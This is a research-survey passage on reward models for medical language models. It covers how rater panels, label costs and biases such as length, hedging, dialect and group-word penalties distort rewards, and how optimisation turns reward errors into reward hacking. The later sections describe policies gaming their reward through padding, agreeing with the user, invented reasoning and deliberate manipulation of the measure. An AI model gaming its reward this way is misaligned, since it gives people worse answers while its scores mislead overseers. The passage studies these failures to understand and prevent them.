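A reward model fitted to the majority votes of physician panels becomes more certain as the panels grow, even if physicians' opinions stay the same. Suppose that 70% of all physicians would prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model fitted to individual votes would learn a gap of 0.85 between the two rewards. A panel of three would favour A 78% of the time, and fitting to these majorities would give a gap of 1.29. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, this raises the optimal policy's probability of giving A from 84% to 93%. With eleven physicians per panel, the majority would favour A 92% of the time,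 and the gap would grow to 2.47.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this decisiveness in reward models trained on general, non-medical data. One model, fitted to combined scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they had strong and opposite preferences. Training on every individual vote made the Bradley–Terry models less confident, but they remained nearly as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. An ordinary reward model can represent disagreement among raters only by giving both answers similar scores.

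Zhang and colleagues examined the causes of disagreement and found that more than three-quarters of it involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. Plain errors in the answers contributed to 14–24% of the disputed examples.

Only two graders assessed 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so any disagreement between them leaves no majority. Some developers discard evenly split examples. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) excludes the 22% of its samples on which disagreeing raters roughly cancelled out, on the grounds that they would add noise. The reward model is then trained without close calls but must still score them when the policy produces them. Test sets can have a similar gap. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for medical reward models, three general practitioners labelled the answers and settled uncertain cases by majority vote, so a reward model gets full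 credit for a confident judgement that matches two doctors and contradicts the third.

### Whose judgement should count

Whether a majority vote distorts the data depends on what the labels are supposed to be. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater:

- **Extension.** The rater applies the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider, and they may overrule any label they think wrong. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT in these terms and favoured raters who agreed with them.
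- **Evidence.** The rater tells the designers something they do not know, which may be a fact or what some community thinks.
- **Authority.** The raters decide on behalf of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

The right choice of raters depends on how their ratings will be used. If the ratings are evidence about facts, they should come from experts, and agreement between the experts is a sensible check. If the ratings are evidence about opinion, they should come from a representative sample, and designers should keep the proportions of the vote because they want to measure how opinion is divided. If the raters have the authority to decide, they should also be representative, but it makes no sense to remove people from the pool for disagreeing.

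Coyne gives the correctness of a medication dose as an example where ratings are evidence about a fact. In such cases, it is appropriate for a majority vote to exaggerate the raters' agreement. If three physicians are each independently correct 70% of the time, their majority is correct 78% of the time, so the larger gap in reward brings the model closer to the truth. This fails if the physicians share a mistake. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if the designers trained them to apply a common guideline, as Med-RewardBench's designers did, because some of the agreement then reflects the guideline.

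Whether a frightened person will understand an answer is also a question of fact, but patients can judge it better than physicians. Their preferences are relevant evidence about clarity, tone and whether a reply addressed their worry, so the bariatric patients' complaint that physicians wrote too little deserves attention. Patients' preferences are poor evidence, however, that a reply has no dangerous omissions.

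Other questions have no expert answer. A patient may have to decide whether a few more months of life are worth severe nausea. A physician can describe the odds but has no special standing to make the choice. The patient's authority here covers only their own treatment, unlike the kind Coyne describes, which comes from representing the population. If a developer pooled many such choices into a reward, the policy would learn to recommend whatever the majority had chosen. Raters could instead judge whether an answer sets out the options, asks what matters to the person, and respects the reply. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that clinical language models differ in the values they assume by default and in how far they respond to a patient's stated preferences.

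Most medical answers raise several of these questions at once, so Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) describes a validation study in which clinicians compared answers on seven criteria, including safety, trust and patient autonomy. This only partly meets the recommendation, because clinicians judged every criterion, even whether an answer would earn a patient's trust. With separate labels, someone must also decide how to weigh safety against clarity, and Coyne acknowledges that this weighting needs its own justification.

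### The supply of expert labels

Expert labels are scarce even where recruitment is easy. Wu and colleagues let clinicians join MedArena through Doximity, a professional network to which more than 80% of American doctors belong. In about eight months, 357 clinicians contributed 1,571 preferences. That is an average of fewer than five each, compared with roughly 800 prompts for each InstructGPT contractor.

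Paying physicians is faster. For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for 632.2 hours of work, a total of $15,172.80. That is $2.16 and about five and a half minutes per question, including time spent revising and checking the written criteria used to train the project's models. Clinicians on MedArena spent an average of two and a half minutes on a single comparison, though half took less than 55 seconds. If the ClinAlign hours include the three labels per pair, its physicians worked quickly, which may explain some of their disagreement. Their hourly rate was also low; at $150 an hour, the same work would have cost about $95,000.

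Reliable labels for individual answers could require far more physicians. In the study of connective tissue diseases, the reliability of one physician's rating was 0.109 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging five physicians' ratings raised it to 0.379. By the standard formula for averaging, reaching 0.8 would take about 33 physicians per answer. This is probably a pessimistic case, because the physicians rated nearly all the answers favourably, which left little difference between answers for a reliability measure to detect.

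To test directly whether experts' labels produce a better model and so justify their expense, researchers could train one model on those labels and another on lay labels for the same pairs. Lyu and colleagues had both physicians' and users' labels but trained only on criteria derived from the physicians' consensus. MultiPref, a general dataset of about 10,000 pairs, would also allow the comparison, since each pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead draws one of the four labels at random for training, to imitate ordinary data collection.

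There is better evidence for using careful raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that keeping only the labels of attentive users improved DPO training, by amounts that varied with the set-up. *RE-PO* (2025) gives less weight to raters whom its method estimates to be unreliable. With MultiPref and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which another language model judges, from 39.3% to 44.4%. Neither result shows that medical expertise would produce a similar gain. Reweighting could even reduce the influence of expertise if the method treats dissent as a sign of unreliability, because the one physician on a panel who recognises sleep apnoea would then count for less than the colleagues who missed it.

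## Biases measured in current reward models

A reward model's biases are easier to study than those of the raters who supplied its preference labels, because the model will score any text a researcher gives it. A researcher can automatically lengthen thousands of answers and see how the scores change, whereas testing how physicians react to longer answers requires recruiting physicians.

### Changing one feature at a time

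The obvious way to look for a length bias is to check whether longer answers get higher scores. But longer answers are often better answers, so a correlation proves little. A cleaner test takes one answer, changes a single feature that should not affect its quality, and compares the two scores:

effect of the feature = r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)

Both terms use the same prompt x, so the arbitrary shift b(x) that comparisons leave undetermined cancels. The effect is still in the units of one reward model, and these units vary a lot between models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, report that the average gap between good and bad answers on the same benchmark was 10.7 points for one reward model and 2.8 for another. Researchers therefore usually pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the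 correct answer scores higher. If a change of wording alters that percentage, the wording is outweighing correctness in some pairs.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, a test in which a language model rewrites incorrect answers to make them longer, format them as lists or give them a more positive tone, while keeping the error. A reward model passes if it still scores the correct answer higher. Because only the incorrect answer is changed, the test detects a reward model that overrates long answers but not one that underrates them, which would pass more easily than an unbiased one.

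Fein and colleagues audited five reward models using tests that can detect bias in either direction. Skywork trained three of them in the same way from different language models (Llama with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion). The Allen Institute for AI made the fourth, also from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, based on DeBERTa, an older network. The table shows some of the results and each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

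| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Correct answer beats wrong one, normal length | Same, with the correct answer padded | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Correlation of favoured confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 0.27 |
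| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 0.07 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 0.00 |

### Length

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Math suits this test because a solution can vary widely in length and still be correct. An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was the original or the expanded version.

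Padding the correct solution changed the accuracy of all five reward models. The DeBERTa model's accuracy was no better than chance when solutions were of normal length, but rose to 84% when the correct one was padded, an increase that must be due to the padding. The four newer models' accuracy instead fell by 7 to 25 points, so in many cases a wrong answer of normal length outscored a padded correct one.

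Some of this fall may be justified. A reader could reasonably mark down a solution for spending a tedious 500 words or so on a child's arithmetic problem, though hardly below a wrong answer. The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes when it padded the solutions, and Fein and colleagues describe checking only the originals.

The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. Padding hurt the Allen Institute's model most, but its scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.37), which may be because the longer answers there are better. When Fein and colleagues had the five reward models score 64 ordinary answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was between −0.06 and 0.17 for every model. The heavy penalty therefore seems to apply more to deliberate padding than to the length differences in normal sampling.

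### Hedging and stated confidence

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer, in place of "The answer is". They used questions from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A reward model that is competent at a task should, they argue, produce this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

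The order allows a reward model to score a correct answer lower for needless hedging, as long as the penalty is smaller than the value of being correct. In practice, the penalty is often larger. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often the five models scored it above a plainly stated wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged correct answer higher on only 26.5% of the GSM8K questions, compared with between 43% and 67% on the other three collections.

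The last step in the order fails even more often. A wrong answer should score higher when it expresses doubt, but on GSM8K the same Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one less than 1% of the time. The only exception among the five models and four collections was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

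The Skywork Llama reward model seems to mark down hedging even where it lacks good grounds for certainty. On MMLU, a set of examination questions in 57 subjects, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version for 99.7% of the questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it could not.

If the penalty carries over to medical advice, a reply that begins "I can't be certain, but this could be sleep apnoea" might well score below one that confidently diagnoses ordinary insomnia. It may not carry over, because the test put a stock phrase in front of a very short answer. A doctor's hedge usually comes with a reason and a next step, which might prevent the penalty.

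Fein and colleagues also tested *stated confidence* by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the end of an answer. They recorded which label gave the correct answer its highest score and whether the reward model could pick out that answer from the alternatives. A well-calibrated reward model would score high confidence best on questions it gets right and low confidence best on those it gets wrong. Among the five models tested, the highest rank correlation between preferred label and correctness was 0.35, which, when squared, accounts for about 12% of the variation. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation was zero.

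### The order of the options

When a user lists several possibilities and asks which is right, the order of the list should make no difference. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through the list and measured how often the reward model gave it the highest score. (Moving an option changes the prompt, so the raw scores would not have been comparable.)

With options labelled A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions of the correct option ranged from 0.8 points, for the Skywork Llama model on MMLU, to 27.7 points, for the DeBERTa model on mathematics. In a second version, the options appeared in a sentence without letters, and the answer was worded identically whether the correct option came first or last. The DeBERTa model was 37 points more accurate on mathematics when the correct option came last. The newer models were generally more accurate when it came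 first, by 24 points on mathematics for the Skywork Llama model but by less than 2 points on MMLU.

This position bias is hard to anticipate because it varies between subjects. A developer who tested the Skywork model only on MMLU would conclude that it had little or no position bias.

### The writing style of particular models

Much preference data now consists of text written by language models, so a reward model might learn to reward the manner of a particular one. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers that 24 language models had given to real users' prompts. They calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models m:

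s_m = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

Dividing by length makes long and short answers comparable. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that is predictable under every model, so a high Δs_m means the answer is more typical of m than of the other models. If style were unrelated to the reward, the score and Δs_m would be uncorrelated.

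The correlations are mostly weak, with an average size of about 0.1. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 models, while the DeBERTa model gave it higher scores. The largest correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

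This is the least secure of the five findings because the test doesn't hold content fixed. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may be better, and those that resemble Llama 2's may be worse. There is also little sign that reward models favour the language model they started from, although earlier work found a slight preference. Text typical of Llama 3.1 correlated about as strongly with the scores of the Skywork model that started from Llama (0.19) as with those of the one that started from the larger Qwen (0.17).

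### Where the biases come from

Some biases come from the preference data. If the answers that raters chose for their accuracy also tend to have an authoritative tone, the reward model can learn to reward the tone itself. Wang and colleagues argue that such features come to dominate because they are easy to recognise and remain when training reduces many considerations to a single score.

Developers who notice a bias may try to remove it from the data, which can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' penalty on padding to datasets curated to discourage verbosity. They didn't test this by training with and without the curation, but their results allow a rough comparison. Two reward models that started from Llama 8B but were trained differently lost 7 and 25 points when the correct answer was padded. Two with the same training but different 8-billion-parameter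 starting models lost 7 and 14 points. This suggests that training matters more than the starting model for this bias, though three models are very few to judge by.

A reward model can also inherit biases from the language model it is built from, which has absorbed associations from web text that fitting to comparisons may not erase. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and there were about 128,000 candidates for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. Of two reward models trained by the same developer, the Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom".

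*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models with lists of words that psychologists use to study two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement ("success", "skills") and *communion* covers relationships ("friends", "love"). The models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half positive ("the greatest thing ever") and half negative ("the worst thing ever"). For the positive versions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative versions, as expected if each family is biased toward those values. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any reward training.

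One experiment trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Further runs on a different dataset used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and the two models became close only with roughly 100,000. Even with that many, reward models that started from Qwen still differed from both.

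The experiment tested only one pair of values, agency and communion, and used one-word answers, which are far from what chatbots normally write. Nobody has shown that the difference affects how a trained policy behaves. But the experiment shows that identical preference data can produce different rewards, and it gives an idea of how much data is needed to override the starting point. Medical datasets are much smaller. The ClinAlign physicians labelled 7,034 pairs, and a reward model fitted to that many would probably keep much of what it inherited.

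In Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper, reward models tended to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. After accounting for how positive each word is, this still held for two, five or eight of the ten models, depending on the question. This may be another sign of inheritance, because a language model learns word frequencies from its original training text, and they should have no bearing on what people prefer.

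### Social groups and dialects

In the exhaustive search, some words for groups of people also ranked near the bottom. To compare the reward models with human opinion, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors see two items, such as people or concepts, and choose which they rank higher. Among the roughly 7,500 items on the site, visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the average rank across the ten reward models was about 6,600th.

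The visitors were volunteers who saw pictures as well as words, so they are an imperfect standard, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places. Christian and colleagues suspect the cause is harmlessness training, in which words for minority groups appear more often in the offensive answers that raters reject than in the answers they choose, so the words themselves get low scores. They couldn't check this against the training data, but one of their results fits it. When they searched for the short sequences that one reward model scored lowest, "Jews" appeared both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A reward model that had learned hostility would have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both look more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all, which could still teach a policy to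 avoid talking about its members.

Reward models can also be biased by how people write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and they frequently scored those texts lower than their counterparts. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem, in which words placed before a query affect the reward model's preferences.

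*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports that all eight reward models it tested gave different groups statistically significantly different average scores. The differences were smaller in the two models that ranked highest on the original RewardBench. The paper calls the groups demographic but presents its comparison by subject. Differences in average score are weaker evidence of bias than differences within matched pairs, since the groups' texts may differ in other ways.

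None of these audits reports a separate result for medical text. MMLU includes questions on clinical knowledge and professional medicine, but Fein and colleagues report only results for the whole collection. The matched-pair designs would be easy to apply to medical text. A researcher could write the sleep patient's message in two dialects, or hedge a diagnosis that physicians had confirmed, and count how often the better reply still scored higher.

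### Why a high benchmark score does not rule these biases out

RewardBench 2 measures how often a reward model scores a good answer above the bad answers to the same prompt. Suppose that a reward is the sum of an answer's quality q and a bias w on some feature f, so that r = q + w·f. The good answer wins whenever

(difference in q) + w · (difference in f) > 0

If both answers have equal amounts of a feature that the reward model overrates, the bias cancels and the benchmark can't detect it. If the better answer has more of the feature, the bias raises accuracy, as it did when the DeBERTa model compared long correct solutions with shorter wrong ones. The bias lowers accuracy only when it favours the worse answer by more than the difference in quality.

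Benchmarks may contain few questions that pair a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one. If 3% of a benchmark's questions did, a reward model that failed them all would lose three points. The top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard were about five points apart, so a model with this fault could still rank among them.

Fein and colleagues' results show that the Skywork Llama model's score on RewardBench 2 depends little on its response to hedging phrases. When they altered the model to suppress that response, the share of GSM8K questions on which a hedged correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 26.5% to 68.1%, while the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 89.4% to 89.3%.

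Reward models with good benchmark scores can also disagree widely in how they rank other items. Christian and colleagues studied ten models from the upper part of the original RewardBench leaderboard. When the models ranked the 7,500 items from the website, the average correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means that two models ordered between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs differently on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

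A bias affects a reward model's benchmark score only when it decides a comparison, but a policy trained with a reward model that penalizes hedging can stop hedging in all its answers.

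## How optimisation turns reward errors into reward hacking

Best-of-N sampling and training both favour answers whose scores are too high. For example, suppose that each draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts will score about 3.5 points above the mean on average, but only half of that gap comes from higher quality. The other half is error, which averages zero across all 100 drafts but about 1.8 points in the one the user receives.

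Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, an answer whose score is s points above average has an expected quality of

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points above average. Errors of this kind waste some of the optimisation but do no harm, because the fraction is always positive and a higher score still means a better answer on average.

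True quality can fall as the score rises only if the reward model's errors get worse during optimisation. This can happen when the policy starts producing text unlike the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the preference data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training will then push answers past the point where extra length helps.

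A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still fail in this way. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except for one rare kind, which it overrates by 10 points and which the reference policy produces once in 10,000 answers. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.001 points, and a test on 1,000 of them would probably include none of the rare kind. If all answers are equally good, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces the rare kind 69% of the time, because optimisation multiplies its odds by exp(10) ≈ 22,000. The average error on the optimal policy's answers is then 6.9 points.

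Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an *error-regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But 0.001 points was not low enough in the example, and the rarer the overrated answers are, the smaller the average error can be despite them.

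This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four versions. In the *regressional* version, selecting for high scores also selects for random error. In the *extremal* version, optimisation leaves the range where the measure works. In the *causal* version, a feature such as length correlates with quality but does not cause it, so adding more of it does not improve quality. In the *adversarial* version, the policy deliberately manipulates the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

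### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen quality fall under optimisation but had rarely measured it carefully, because each measurement requires many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a *gold reward model*, a fixed network whose score counts as the truth. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

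With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. A larger b means an earlier and steeper decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal errors. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms, so one can calculate the whole curve. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an illustration.

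| Drafts (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, and the first ten drafts provide 83% of the gain at that peak. Past it, quality declines so slowly that choosing from 60,000 drafts still gives a better answer than taking a single draft. But the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop adding drafts.

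Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. It implies a gentler decline after the peak than the best-of-N formula does. The gain returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice that distance for best-of-N.

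Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N does for the same improvement, because each step builds on the previous one, while best-of-N only picks among the initial policy's own drafts. A given KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

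Larger proxies were more robust, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

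These curves show only the total effect. Wang and colleagues regard overoptimisation as the combined result of specific exploits, such as padding, agreeing with the user and inventing reasoning. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common, at least at first, if the behaviour correlates positively with the reward among the reference policy's answers.

### The KL penalty and extreme errors

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL divergence in their experiments. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also consider refitting the reward model to fresh human labels as the policy changes. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d and the coefficients stay the same, their formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k, but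 they did not test this.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If they are *heavy-tailed*, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference policy.

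Such a policy avoids the penalty because it rarely gives the overrated answer. Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a worthless answer that the reward model scores at a million points. Raising that probability to 0.1% adds 1,000 points to the average reward but only about 0.04 to the KL divergence, and 99.9% of the answers are unchanged. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had errors consistent with light tails. But light tails don't rule out a decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured if the errors also depend on the kind of answer, as they do when a reward model overrates length.

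### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It contains a large stock of possible answers, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being suitable for a given prompt. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing their quality or the prompt to come. The reference policy picks a suitable answer without regard to quality. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its expected gain in true quality is then at most

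σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality between KL divergence and averages. If Δ is the gain, then for every positive number t,

t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

where the last term comes from the normal distribution of quality. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). The gain can therefore grow no faster than in proportion to d, which matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve.

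M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer learns nothing about the others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even with their exact quality known, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. Setting m to 2pM + 1, where the 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average answer, gives the second term, the limit from the data.

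A developer can come close to this bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their complete ranking. For large datasets, the gain is then within a factor of about √2 of the bound, even when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the data limit surprisingly little. If p = 0.01, the limit is 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ with a million, an increase of only 37% for a hundred times as much data. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since raising K above log(1 + 2pM) gains nothing. That threshold is 5.3 for the smaller dataset, or about 550 drafts in best-of-N, and 9.9 for the larger, or about 54,000 drafts.

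The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. The proof assumes a proxy equal to the exact expected quality of each answer given the data, and optimising harder against such a proxy never makes the answers worse on average. Average quality can therefore decline only if the reward model's scores differ from these expected values.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 answers to each and used the gold model to compare them in 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the dataset size M from 600 to 300,000 pairs by adding prompts, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward at any N they tried.

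A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless labels (R² 0.970–0.992) and 95–96% with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. Replacing best-of-N with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty gave almost the same results.

This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well with noiseless labels (0.990 against 0.992) and slightly better with noisy ones. The square root's advantage was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two shapes are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. The peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found the best N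 using the gold model, which a developer would not have. They also did not train a policy.

### Proxies that would be safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Even if imperfect, an unhackable proxy would be safe to optimise in a strong sense, because no policy change that raised the average proxy reward could lower the average true reward.

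They prove that such proxies are almost never available. If the possible policies include every small change to some policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, in which case any remaining errors don't matter.

The earlier rewards U and V for the sleep question show why the condition is so strict. They rank the three answers identically and differ only in the score for the list of habits. Suppose U is the true reward and V is the proxy. A policy that always gives the list averages 1.8 under U and 0.2 under V. A policy that tosses a coin between asking about snoring (2.0 under both) and recommending the nightly sleeping pill (0 under both) averages 1.0 under either reward. Moving from the list to the coin toss raises the proxy by 0.8 and lowers the true reward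 by 0.8. This can happen because average reward weights each answer's score by its probability, so it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A proxy that ranks every individual answer correctly can therefore still rank policies wrongly when some of them mix answers.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It still applies to just the policies that score close to the maximum, or just those that are nearly deterministic. It does not apply to a finite list of policies, for which useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because the robot would rate cleaning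 only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the policies it ranks wrongly, and the definition ignores how much true reward would be lost. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser definition based on a starting policy. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the true reward below the starting policy's level. Under this definition, hacking in the best-of-N example would occur only beyond d = 4, although quality starts to fall at d = 2.

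### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality can still rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than those in the dataset.

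The win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse before finishing the first pass. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it, especially with IPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

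The DPO loss depends only on the policy's probabilities for answers in the preference data, so the probabilities of other answers are poorly controlled. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. The loss is lowest when the policy gives these two answers equal probability. Both could be at 50%, but both could also be near zero, with nearly 100% on the third answer, which no rater has seen. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

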